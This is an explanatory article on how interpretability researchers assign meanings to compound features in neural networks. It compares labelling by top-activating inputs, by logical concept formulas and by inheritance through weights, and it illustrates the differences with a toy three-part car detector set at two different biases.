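# How compound features in neural networks are given meanings

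## What a compound feature is, and what it takes to give it a meaning

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a trained neural network does by examining the computations inside it. People design a network's training procedure but not what the network learns from it, so its internal units have no names at first. When researchers notice that a unit responds to, say, curves in an image classifier or Polish surnames in a language model, they attach a description to it, called a *label*. An internal unit that researchers treat as standing for something is called a *feature*.

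Many features are compounds of simpler ones. An image classifier detects edges and curves in its early layers, then uses them to detect wheels or floppy ears in later layers. Researchers disagree about what to base a compound's label on. They can use the labels of its parts, the inputs that activate the unit most strongly, or the unit's effect on the network's output. These methods can give different labels to the same unit. An example with three inputs and a threshold is enough to show why, but it requires some definitions first.

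### Neurons, directions and superposition

A network processes its input in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, its *activations*, which can be treated as a vector. An entry in the list is called a *neuron* if something in the architecture singles out the individual entries. Usually this is a non-linear function that acts on each entry separately, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The feed-forward layers of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, have neurons. The *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer of a transformer adds its output, does not. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using word embeddings as the example. One could change the axes of such a space, reverse the change in the next weights, and have an identical model. Anything meaningful in the residual stream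 therefore has to be a *direction*, a particular mixture of entries.

The working assumption is that features are directions and that their vectors add. If two features with directions W₁ and W₂ are present at strengths x₁ and x₂, the activation vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. Elhage and colleagues caution that the features themselves are almost certainly non-linear functions of the input, and that only the step from features to activation vector is linear. The vectors of a compound's parts may therefore add even when their meanings do not. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats the assumption as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and lists counterexamples.

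Neurons proved to be awkward units because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is *superposition*: the network stores more features than the layer has dimensions. The directions cannot then all stand at right angles to one another, and each feature interferes slightly with others. Elhage and colleagues showed that this can happen by training very small networks on artificial data. Each of n features was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze these n numbers into fewer dimensions with a matrix W and then rebuild them:

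x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

When the network had only two dimensions to store five features that were nearly always present, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. As the features became sparse (rarely present), it stored additional ones at angles to each other, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

In the opposed pair, two features share one dimension, with directions +1 and −1 and a bias of zero. If only the first is present, at strength 1, the stored number is 1, the two readings are 1 and −1, and the ReLU turns them into 1 and 0, which is correct. The second feature alone is also recovered correctly. If both are present at strength 1, the stored number is 0 and both features are lost, so the arrangement works as long as they seldom occur together. When directions overlap so that an absent feature gets a small positive reading, a negative bias b pushes that reading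 below zero and the ReLU sets it to 0.

Superposition is known to occur in toy networks. Barez and colleagues still consider it a hypothesis for large language models, because neurons can have several unrelated meanings even when features do not outnumber neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If an activation vector is a sum of a few directions out of a large stock, one can try to recover the stock. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network trained for this purpose on the activations h of one layer:

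z = ReLU(Eh + b),  ĥ = Dz + c

The entries of z are the *latents*, and there are usually several times as many of them as h has dimensions. Each latent has an *encoder vector*, a row of E, which determines when it fires, and a *decoder vector*, a column of D, which it contributes to the reconstruction ĥ in proportion to its activation. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises the sum of the latent activations, so that only a few latents fire on any one input. Designers usually fix the decoder vectors at length 1, since training could otherwise shrink z and lengthen D to match, lowering the penalty without making the activations sparser.

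An SAE describes the activations at one place in the network. It does not describe how the network got from one place to the next. A *transcoder* has the same two equations, but h is now the input of a feed-forward layer and training compares the result with that layer's output, so the first term of the loss becomes ‖MLP(h) − (Dz + c)‖², where MLP stands for the feed-forward layer. The transcoder is a sparse substitute for the layer. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, developed the method because of a difficulty with SAEs. Between an SAE latent before a feed-forward layer and one after it lie a great many neurons, each with its own non-linearity, and the influence of the earlier latent on the later one changes from input to input. Between two transcoder latents in different layers, at the same token (a word or piece of a word), the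 direct contribution of latent i to latent j is simply

zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

where dᵢ is the decoder vector of the earlier latent and eⱼ the encoder vector of the later one. Only zᵢ depends on the input. The dot product is fixed once training ends, and it serves as a connection weight between the two latents.

Dunefsky and colleagues use an example about surnames to explain why such a weight is useful. Suppose an experiment on one input shows that a latent for Polish surnames helps to activate a later latent. That experiment cannot show whether a latent for English surnames would also activate the later latent, or whether the later latent stays off on some inputs where the Polish one is active. Without knowing both, we cannot tell whether the later latent stands for surnames in general, Polish surnames, or something narrower.

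### Vehicle and content

So far, "feature" has meant a unit inside the network, but the word often refers to what such a unit represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) separates the two meanings with a distinction from the philosophy of mind. The *vehicle* of a representation is the internal state that does the representing, such as a neuron's activity or a direction in activation space. Its *content* is the object, property, relation or fact outside the system that the vehicle represents. For example, the lines on a map are vehicles, and the coast is their content.

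Researchers use "feature" both for the vehicle in the network and for what it represents, sometimes within a single paper. The blog post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples. In a 2020 paper on circuits, Chris Olah and colleagues write that "Features are connected by weights", which can only be true of vehicles. They also describe neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", which are parts of dogs. Elhage and colleagues mostly use the word for properties of the input, such as the colour red, but one of their working definitions makes features "neurons in sufficiently large models".

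Recent papers define *feature* differently. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), a feature is a pattern in the input data, and the direction that encodes it is called the feature vector. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) takes a feature to be a unit of an SAE and treats its relation to human concepts as a separate question. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, include neurons, directions, dictionary elements and circuit nodes among the things called features. Barez and colleagues define a feature more strictly, as a structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. A latent that corresponds to no concept is therefore an unlabelled feature under the SAE definition but not a feature under theirs. Using *feature* for the vehicle and discussing its content separately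 is the least confusing policy, and the one that suits compounds best.

The policy matters because "the car feature is made of the wheel feature and the window feature" can mean two things. It can mean that the car unit takes input from the wheel unit and the window unit, which one can check in the weights. It can also be a claim about the features' contents, that wheels and windows are part of what a car is. Both may be true, but neither implies the other. For example, a car unit might well take input from a unit for asphalt, though asphalt is not part of a car. Anyone who labels a compound feature from its parts therefore needs an argument for inferring the second claim from the first.

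### Three ways to be a compound

A compound feature is a feature built from other features, called its *component features*. In the most familiar kind, the network computes a feature in a later layer from features in earlier layers. For example, the wheel detector is built from curves and edges, and a transcoder latent is built from earlier features through its connection weights.

Another sort of compound feature is a direction that equals a combination of other directions in the same layer. The penalty on z encourages SAEs to learn these. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of red things that are often triangles. An SAE can represent a red triangle with one latent for "red" and one for "triangle", or with a single latent for "red triangle". Suppose the two directions are at right angles and each is present at strength 1. With separate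 latents, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. The sum of the two vectors has length √2, so with a single latent pointing along it, the penalty is only about 1.41. It is lower whether or not the network itself treats red triangles as a kind.

Which feature counts as the compound depends on the units one starts from. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, compares two ways of encoding coloured shapes. The first has a neuron for every pair of colour and shape. The second has separate neurons for colours and shapes, so a red square activates one of each. In the second code, "red square" is the compound and "red" is a component. In the first, "red" is the compound and "red square" is a component, because adding up the neurons for red squares, red circles and red triangles gives a direction that tracks redness exactly. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, would find this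 direction easily. Olah nevertheless holds that the first code has no red feature, because no unit in it has the function of representing red.

A compound can also be a set of features that are active together, with no single unit for the whole. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matches SAE latents to attributes such as "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat". Several latents may jointly match one attribute, so all three attributes may share a latent for "yellow" while each has other latents for the rest of its content. A procedure that allows only one latent per attribute cannot recover this structure. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) treats the set of active latents itself as a unit of analysis. Its evidence, which it describes as preliminary, comes from clustering experiments on natural text and a study of a toy model.

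The meaning of a set of active neurons can be undetermined even when each neuron in it has a clear meaning. In Olah's code with separate neurons for colours and shapes, a red circle next to a blue square activates the neurons for red, blue, circle and square. A red square next to a blue circle activates exactly the same set, because nothing in the set records which colour goes with which shape. The code with a neuron for each colour-shape pair avoids this problem but needs more neurons.

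These kinds of compound feature overlap. For example, a "red triangle" latent may be a mixture of two directions in its own layer and also be computed from colour and shape latents in the previous layer.

### One detector with two biases

Interpreting a compound feature requires knowing both its parts and how they combine. The compound may need all its parts, any one of them may be enough, or one part may cancel the effect of another.

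Consider a car detector with three inputs, *wheel*, *window* and *car body*. Each is 1 if the part is present in the picture and 0 if it is absent. Each has a weight of 1. The detector adds up its inputs, adds a bias, and passes the result through a ReLU:

car = ReLU(wheel + window + body + bias)

Now give it a bias of −2, and then a bias of −0.5.

| Parts present | Sum of inputs | Output with bias −2 | Output with bias −0.5 |
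|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| any one | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| any two | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| all three | 3 | 1 | 2.5 |

With a bias of −2, the detector fires only on the complete car. With a bias of −0.5, it fires on anything that has at least one of the parts, such as a lone wheel or a house with a window, though it fires hardest on the complete car. With a bias of −1.5, it would fire on anything that has at least two of the parts.

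The two detectors have identical incoming weights and identical *top-activating inputs*, the inputs on which they take their highest values. These are pictures with a wheel, a window and a car body. A researcher who looked only at the weights, or only at the top-activating inputs, would give both detectors the same label. But one detector fires on one of the eight possible combinations of the three parts, while the other fires on seven.

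*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes this difference easy to state. It defines a concept as a set of data points and compares the set a person has in mind with the set on which a unit, or a group of units, fires. It also shows that finding the units that have learned a concept and finding the concept that interprets a unit can give different matches. For example, a search for units that are active on every complete car would find the any-part detector. But "car" is a poor interpretation of that detector's activity, because a lone wheel also activates it.

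An input can also suppress a detector. If the any-part detector has a fourth connection, from a unit for bicycle frames, with a weight of −3, a wheel on a bicycle no longer activates it, since 1 − 3 − 0.5 is negative. A car with a bicycle on its roof doesn't activate it either, since 3 − 3 − 0.5 is also negative. The strongest inputs are still cars without bicycles, and nobody could guess from them that bicycles affect the detector, though the effect is visible in the weights.

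In the example, the weights and bias are enough to determine how the parts combine, but only because the inputs are 0 or 1. Latents have graded activations. If the wheel signal could rise to 2.5, the detector with a bias of −2 would fire at 0.5 on a wheel alone, so it would no longer require all three parts. To know how the parts combine, one therefore also needs the range of values they take on real inputs, which can't be read from the detector itself.

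### What could fix the meaning

Williams and colleagues ask what determines the content of a vehicle, and mention its relations to inputs, outputs, training examples and other vehicles as candidates. Philosophers call an answer to this question a theory of content. Interpretability researchers mostly have methods rather than theories, but each method for labelling compounds amounts to an answer.

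The first approach, called *inheritance*, takes the content of a compound from its parts. It traces the component features through the weights and combines their labels into a label for the compound. Applied to the weights alone, it gives both car detectors the label "wheel, window and car body", but the "and" is correct for only one of them.

Researchers more often take the content from the *strongest inputs*: they collect the inputs that activate a feature most and have a person or a language model describe what they share. They also use this method to judge the quality of a set of latents. Dunefsky and colleagues compared 50 transcoder latents with 50 SAE latents from a 410-million-parameter language model by looking at the strongest examples for each latent without knowing which type it was. They found a pattern in 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents. This is fair evidence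 that the strongest examples of these latents have something in common, but it is not evidence about the weaker examples. Joshi and colleagues add that a label that correctly predicts when a feature fires establishes an association but doesn't show what the feature does in the network.

A feature's meaning can also be defined by its *effects*, as whatever it makes the network do. On this view, the car example leaves the detectors' meanings open because it doesn't specify where they send their output. If both feed a unit that makes the network answer "car", then both mean "car", and the second detector's firing on a lone wheel is an error.

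The dispute between these answers depends on three questions of fact. The first is whether the inputs that activate a feature most strongly represent the rest. If most features were like the detector with a bias of −2, looking only at the strongest inputs would be harmless. The second is whether a compound has a definite set of parts. SAEs of different sizes divide the same activations differently, and a specific latent sometimes activates in place of a general one, so the list of parts may depend on which SAE is used. The third is whether the meanings of the parts add up to the meaning of the whole. Inheritance works only if they do, or at least if there is a known rule for combining them. The view that defines meaning by effects has a similar problem, because a feature whose effect changes with whatever else is active has no single effect from which to read a meaning.

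## Meaning read from the inputs that activate a feature most strongly

Labelling a feature by its strongest inputs requires no knowledge of how the network computes it, so a compound feature deep in the network is no harder to label this way than an edge detector in the first layer. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) defines a neural representation as any function from an input to a single number, so its method works equally well on one neuron or a combination of several.

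Inheritance doesn't have this advantage, because someone has to label the parts first. If those labels come from the parts' own parts, the chain still has to end somewhere, usually with features that a researcher labelled by looking at inputs. Inheritance therefore usually depends on this method too.

One reason to prefer the strongest inputs to activating inputs in general is that interference from other features is less likely to produce a large activation than a small one. In *FADE*, a framework for evaluating labels, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) explicitly assume that if a feature encodes a concept, its activations are significantly stronger on inputs that express the concept. They call this a strong assumption because it also implies that a correctly labelled feature doesn't fire strongly on anything outside its label.

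### From synthesised images to concept masks

The method began with image networks. *Activation maximisation* looks for the input x that makes a unit's activation f(x) as large as possible. Researchers can search a dataset for such an input or synthesise one by starting from noise and repeatedly changing the pixels to raise the activation. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, cite work on synthesised images from as early as 2009. Synthesised images can show things that no photograph in the dataset contains, but a person still has to decide what they depict. Bykov and colleagues add that researchers have manipulated such images without changing the network's behaviour.

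Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces the person's judgement with a measurement. It needs a *probing dataset*, a collection of images in which annotators have marked where each of a long list of concepts appears. The *mask* for water, for example, is 1 at every pixel that shows water and 0 elsewhere. The method was designed for convolutional units, which apply the same detector at every position in an image and so produce a map of activations. Network Dissection enlarges this map to the size of the image and converts it to a mask too, with a threshold that the unit exceeds at only a small fraction of pixels, commonly 0.5%. The unit's label is the concept whose mask has the highest *intersection over union* (IoU) with the unit's own mask:

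IoU = (pixels in both masks) / (pixels in at least one of them)

La Rosa and Gilpin give a small example with six pixels and three concepts, which we can call A, B and C:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/5 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/4 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/5 |

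Network Dissection would label this unit B. It is the best of the three, but it misses pixel 3 and wrongly includes pixel 4.

### Labels as logical formulas

A low score for the best single concept can mean that a unit responds to nothing we have a name for, or that it responds to a combination of things. To describe combinations, Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, let the label be a formula that joins concepts with AND, OR and NOT. A formula's mask can be computed from the masks of its concepts, so IoU can score a formula the same way it scores a single concept.

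There are far too many formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas use a *beam search*. It scores each concept on its own and keeps the ten best. It then extends each of these with every other concept, using each logical operation, scores the results, and again keeps the ten best. It repeats this step until the formulas reach a maximum length.

Such a search can miss a better formula. Suppose it keeps only one formula at each step for the same six pixels. The first step keeps B. The second finds "B AND A", which covers pixels 1 and 2 and scores 2/3, and adding C can't improve on that. But "(C AND NOT A) OR B" covers pixels 1 to 4 and scores 3/4. The search misses it because "C AND NOT A" covers only pixel 3 and scores 1/3, so the search discards it before it can add B. Keeping ten formulas would solve the problem here, but the same thing can happen with ten formulas and a thousand concepts.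 La Rosa and Gilpin built an algorithm that is guaranteed to find the best formula of the permitted form. They found that when concepts overlapped, 10% to 40% of the formulas from beam search were not the best available.

Mu and Andreas applied their method to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, an image network trained to recognise scenes, using a probing dataset with 1,105 concepts. The method gave one unit the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Network Dissection labels another unit "bullring", but that unit responds to sports fields in general. Its ten-concept formula includes baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts but excludes football fields. The unit's IoU rose from 0.05 with a one-concept formula to 0.17 with the ten-concept formula.

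Across all units, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten. This is a large relative improvement, but a typical unit's mask still overlaps little with its best formula. The longer labels are also more specific. Only 42% of the one-concept labels belonged to a single unit, compared with 97% of the labels with up to three concepts. We should expect much of that increase because there are far more possible formulas than units.

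Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination and that 31% fired for at least some unrelated concepts. The 88 meaningful units were of three sorts:

- Fifty had formulas whose concepts were related in meaning, such as different kinds of tower.
- Twenty-eight had formulas whose concepts looked unrelated but shared a visual property. One was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which describes a detector of vertical rails.
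- Ten detected a narrower version of a known concept, as in the example of water that isn't blue.

The rails detector shows a limit of building a label out of parts. Its formula is accurate within limits, but nobody could work out what the unit detects from knowing what cradles, buses and fire escapes are. The dataset has no mask for vertical rails, so the search had to approximate the concept with objects that have them, and a person had to supply the actual label.

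The formulas do predict some behaviour. The unit for non-blue water contributes to the network's answer "swimming hole", and when Mu and Andreas coloured the water in a picture blue, the answer changed to "grotto". They also studied a network that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. One of its units responds to the word "nobody" in the second sentence. Changing "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking" made the network wrongly report a contradiction.

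"Compositional" here means that the method combines human labels into a formula that fits the unit's activations. The method doesn't use the network's weights or derive the unit's meaning from the network's own parts, so the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" doesn't imply that the network has a water unit, a river unit and a blue unit, or that the blue unit has a negative weight. Mu and Andreas leave open how the network forms and composes concepts between its layers, and they warn against treating a formula as causal proof that the network encodes a concept.

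Still, formulas can express the difference between the two car detectors, one of which fires only when all three parts are present and the other when any part is. Suppose all eight combinations of wheel, window and car body are equally common, and count every picture on which the any-part detector fires. Its mask then covers seven of the eight combinations, so the formula "wheel OR window OR body" has an IoU of 1 and "wheel AND window AND body" has an IoU of 1/7. If the threshold admits only the strongest eighth of the pictures, the mask contains only complete cars. The "AND" formula then has an IoU of 1 and the "OR" formula 1/7, so both detectors get the "AND" formula. Mu and Andreas used a threshold of zero for the sentence network but the top 0.5% for the image network. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) avoids choosing a single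 threshold by dividing a unit's activations into several ranges and finding a formula for each, so weaker activations can have a different label from the strongest.

### Ranking instead of overlap

Masks take a lot of work to draw, and a concept without a mask can't appear in a formula. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) uses a model to draw them. INVERT, by Bykov and colleagues, requires only labels for which images contain a concept, not where it is in them. It keeps the formulas and the beam search but replaces IoU with the *area under the curve* (AUC). Among all pairs of one image with the concept and one without it, the AUC is the share in which the unit's activation is higher on the image with the concept. A score of 1 means that every image with the concept activates the unit more strongly than every image without it, and 0.5 is chance. The AUC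 also has a standard significance test, which matters because the IoU scores of published labels are often so low that the match could be an accident.

INVERT was tested on output units, whose meanings are known because each is trained to recognise a particular class. It recovered the correct class for 73.2% of the output units in a ResNet-18 and 86.9% in a larger network, DenseNet161. Network Dissection was correct for about 19% in both. These results are good evidence that the score works when a unit matches a human category, but weaker evidence about hidden units, which are not trained to match one.

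The label INVERT gives a unit also depends on how broad we want the label to be. For one unit of ResNet-18, Bykov and colleagues obtained three labels by requiring the formula to cover a larger or smaller share of the images. "Recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck" has an AUC of 0.96 and covers 0.3% of the images. A formula that combines recreational vehicles with trucks other than pickups has an AUC of 0.92 and covers 0.7%. A third, which combines public transport with motor vehicles other than cars, has an AUC of 0.82 and covers 1.6%. All three pass the significance test. A single narrow class usually scores best, so a researcher who maximises the AUC will tend to get precise labels that leave out much of what the unit does.

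### Labels written by language models

Methods that choose labels from a fixed list of concepts are poorly suited to language models, whose features may represent a grammatical construction, a tone or a type of misspelling that isn't on the list. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) instead had GPT-4 write the labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL. Current practice is based on this procedure.

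First, they ran a large collection of texts through GPT-2 XL and recorded each neuron's activation on every token. They then showed GPT-4 the texts with the highest activations, with the neuron's activation on each token, and asked for a short explanation of what activates the neuron. Puri and colleagues report that GPT-4 was shown five texts, while Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report 20 in their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*. Strongly activating texts worked better for producing explanations than random ones.

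The last step was to test the explanation. GPT-4 received the explanation and a new text, without the activations, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Atkinson and Feucht explain that the researchers also tried a more demanding test, in which they replaced the real activations in GPT-2 XL with the predicted ones and measured how much its output changed. This test took a lot of computation, and the correlation was a reasonable substitute, so they mostly used the correlation.

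Of 307,200 neurons, a little over 1,000 had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority scored badly. One cause was that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. When the researchers searched one layer for directions that were easy to explain, the average score on a mixture of strong and random examples was 0.718, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied a stricter standard, that a neuron should fire on all and only the texts that refer to its concept, and found high error rates even among the explanations in which GPT-4 was most confident.

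The correlation score is also biased, because strong activations count for more in a correlation. A label that describes only the strongest inputs can therefore score higher than one that describes every input that activates the feature. For the any-part car detector, suppose again that all eight combinations of parts are equally common. A simulator that predicts 1 for a complete car and 0 for everything else gets a correlation of 0.71. A simulator that predicts 1 whenever any part is present gets only 0.52, even though it correctly predicts when the detector fires.

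Sparse autoencoders have since replaced neurons as the usual thing to label. They have far more units, so cost matters. In 2024 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million latents of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 to $8,500 with its software, depending on the language model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. The basic steps have stayed the same, but researchers now have several ways of scoring a label. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, distinguish these:

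- *Simulation* is the original test, in which a model predicts the activation of each token.
- *Detection* asks a model which of several texts activate the latent, given only the label.
- *Fuzzing* shows a model a text with some tokens marked, and asks whether the marked tokens fit the label.

(They also test a purity score, which comes from FADE.)

The examples used to write labels have changed too. The procedure in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the writer up to ten of a latent's strongest examples, plus five from each quarter of its non-zero activations, so the strongest examples still have extra weight but are no longer the only ones used. It tests the label on separate articles, with activating examples from all four quarters and random examples on which the latent is silent. A harder version of the test uses examples on which the latent is silent but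 a similar one fires. Two language models from different companies write the labels, and each tests the other's. Some recent systems go further and let a model investigate a latent over several rounds. The system in *From Input to Output* (2026) forms hypotheses about both the text that activates a latent and what the latent promotes in the output.

### How reliable the scores are

The scores also have serious problems. van der Ben and colleagues changed one part of the procedure at a time and measured how much the scores of the same latents moved. Drawing a different random set of activating examples from the same collection of texts accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores on Pythia-160M, a small language model, while the type of SAE accounted for less than 7%. On most of the scores, the ten best-labelled latents in one draw were hardly more likely than chance to be among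 the ten best in another. Rewording the label usually made much less difference. The label's meaning therefore does affect the score, but so does which examples happen to be drawn. Detection was the most stable score overall, and fuzzing was unreliable throughout.

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that fuzzing tests can be passed without reading the label. In the stored tests of 500 GPT-2 latents, 91.3% of the activating examples had been cropped to put the strongest token in the middle. A rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked was right 97.9% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of example. The language models that read the label were right 83.8% of the time. On texts cut at random positions, where this rule doesn't work, Chen's scorer reached a correlation of 0.331 with the real activations over 49 latents.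 When the labels were shuffled among the latents, the correlation fell to 0.013. The labels therefore carry information about when the latents fire, but leave most of the variation unexplained.

Another difficulty is that language models both write and grade the labels, and there is no correct answer to compare them with. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lets people compare labels from three different writers with scores from three different tests. It also helps them find the cause of a bad label. For example, if a latent fires on "freind", "adress" and "recieve", and the label describes the meanings of the words but not the misspelling, the writer has missed the pattern. But if a latent fires on texts with nothing in common, the fault is in the SAE, because no writer could label that latent well.

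### The FADE scores and the two car detectors

Puri and colleagues use four scores because a single score can't distinguish these faults. Three of the four compare the label with the feature's activations. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) and *Circuit Insights* (2025) adopted the same four.

*Clarity* measures whether the label is precise enough to produce inputs that activate the feature. A language model writes texts that fit the label, and the experimenter compares the feature's activations on them with its activations on random texts. The score is

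G = |2P − 1|

where P is the share of pairs in which the text that fits the label has the higher activation. This is INVERT's AUC on a different scale, so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. (The published formula gives no credit for ties, which would award a perfect score to a feature that never fires. The calculations below count a tie as half.)

*Responsiveness* uses natural texts, including some that activate the feature most strongly and some that activate it less. A language model rates how strongly each text expresses the concept, as 0, 1 or 2. The experimenter discards the texts rated 1 and calculates G from the rest.

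*Purity* uses the same ratings to measure whether strong activations are exclusive to the concept. The texts are ranked from strongest to weakest activation. For each text that expresses the concept, we calculate the share of texts up to that point in the ranking that express it. Purity is the average of these shares, so unrelated texts near the top lower the score.

*Faithfulness* measures whether the feature affects the model's output as its label suggests. The experimenter sets the feature to various strengths, has the model continue some texts at each strength, and has another model judge how many continuations express the concept. If R₀ is the share with the feature at zero and R is the highest share at any strength, the score is (R − R₀)/(1 − R₀), or zero if R is below R₀. For example, a rise from 10% to 40% gives a score of 0.33.

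Puri and colleagues used real features to show how the scores distinguish different faults. One feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but was labelled "belt". Its responsiveness and purity were high because the label was close, but its clarity was low because texts about belts don't activate it. Another feature responds strongly to "each" but also to many unrelated words, which lowered its clarity and purity. They also found that features with high simulation scores can have low purity. In a Llama model, the top tenth of features by simulation score were barely better than the rest on clarity and responsiveness, and slightly worse on purity.

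Labels made from the examples that activate a feature most strongly did better than the alternatives on clarity, responsiveness and purity, while labels made from the tokens that a feature promotes did better on faithfulness. Average clarity fell from 0.57 to 0.46 when the SAE had 65,000 latents instead of 16,000. Puri and colleagues suspect that the larger SAE divides concepts so finely that the writer struggles to describe the differences.

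The scores can be applied to the car detectors using seven pictures with no car parts and seven that each show a different combination of one or more of the three parts. For simplicity, clarity is measured on the same pictures, and "car" means a picture with all three parts.

| Detector | Label | Clarity and responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| needs all parts | car | 1 | 1 |
| needs all parts | wheel, window or body | 0.14 | 0.57 |
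| needs any part | car | 1 | 1 |
| needs any part | wheel, window or body | 1 | 1 |

The label "wheel, window or body" correctly scores poorly for the detector that needs all parts, but both labels get full marks for the detector that needs only one. Clarity, responsiveness and purity depend on how a feature ranks its inputs, and this detector ranks a complete car highest, so firing at 0.5 on a lone wheel doesn't lower the scores. The ratings can add to the problem, because a judge may well decide that a wheel partly expresses "car" and rate it 1. The experimenter then discards the picture that would distinguish the two detectors.

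A detection test can do better if it includes examples that activate the feature weakly. Of the seven pictures that activate the any-part detector, six are not complete cars, so a model that relies on the label "car" will wrongly predict that the detector is inactive on them. The examples from all four quarters in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* would reveal this mistake. Van der Ben and colleagues define detection as a test that compares only the strongest examples with random ones, and that test would probably miss it.

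Faithfulness can't distinguish the two detectors if they send their output to the same place with the same weights. The experimenter sets the activation directly, which bypasses the bias that makes the detectors different. Both therefore have the same effect at any given strength, and any label is equally faithful to both.

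## Meaning inherited through the weights from earlier features

The same inputs activate both car detectors most strongly, and the detectors differ only in how they are built. Inheritance starts from how a feature is built and labels it based on the features that feed into it.

### The car detector in InceptionV1

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a car detector, a neuron in a fairly late layer of the image classifier InceptionV1. It takes input from earlier features that detect wheels and windows. (*Zoom In An Introduction to Circuits*, a reader's notes on the essay, adds the car body as a third part.) In a convolutional network, the connection between two neurons is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. The car neuron responds to windows at the top of its grid and wheels at the bottom. The weights therefore specify how the parts are arranged as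 well as which parts they are, so a picture of an overturned car should activate the neuron less.

The essay gives more detail about simpler neurons that detect curves. Each takes input from less sophisticated curve detectors. Its weights from an early detector with the same orientation form a 5×5 grid, and the positive weights trace out the curve, so the neuron responds to a matching tangent at each point along it. Its weights from detectors with the opposite orientation are negative. A researcher can therefore tell from the weights what activates the neuron and what suppresses it.

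Weights are attractive as evidence because they help cause a neuron to fire. Its activation depends only on earlier activations, its weights and its bias. The pictures that strongly activate a neuron show what was present when it fired, but not what made it fire. For example, nearly every picture that activates a car neuron may contain asphalt, and the pictures alone can't show whether the asphalt contributed.

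The weights are also the same whichever dataset a researcher uses. Van der Ben and colleagues found that drawing different example texts can change a label's score far more than changing the type of SAE. Weights don't have this sampling problem, and they cover inputs that the dataset lacks.

Claims about weights are also easy to test. If we understand a *circuit*, a set of features and the weights that connect them, we should be able to predict what happens when we edit those weights. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2026) recounts how Nick Cammarata and colleagues went further in 2021 and built a circuit by hand. They sorted the neurons in the first five convolutional layers of InceptionV1 into families and worked out how the families feed one another. Simple edge filters combine into rough lines, which combine into lines and early curves, which combine into full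 curves. They then set the weights of a blank network to match this account and showed the same artificial images to it and to InceptionV1. The handmade curve detectors behaved much like the trained ones.

Rabiza compares this to the way biologists and neuroscientists explain a mechanism. They break it into parts, find out what each part does and how the parts are organised, and sometimes rebuild the whole as a check. Such an explanation must show how the parts are organised, not just list them.

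The handmade circuit shows that the proposed mechanism is enough to detect curves, but it doesn't rule out that something else also activates the original neurons. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of a second cause in the weights, but they didn't understand the role of many smaller weights.

InceptionV1 also contains compounds whose parts are alternatives. One pathway detects dog heads that face left, another detects dog heads that face right, and each inhibits the other. A later neuron takes input from both and fires on a head that faces either way. Its label has to join the parts with "or", because "and" would wrongly imply that the neuron needs both a left-facing and a right-facing head to fire.

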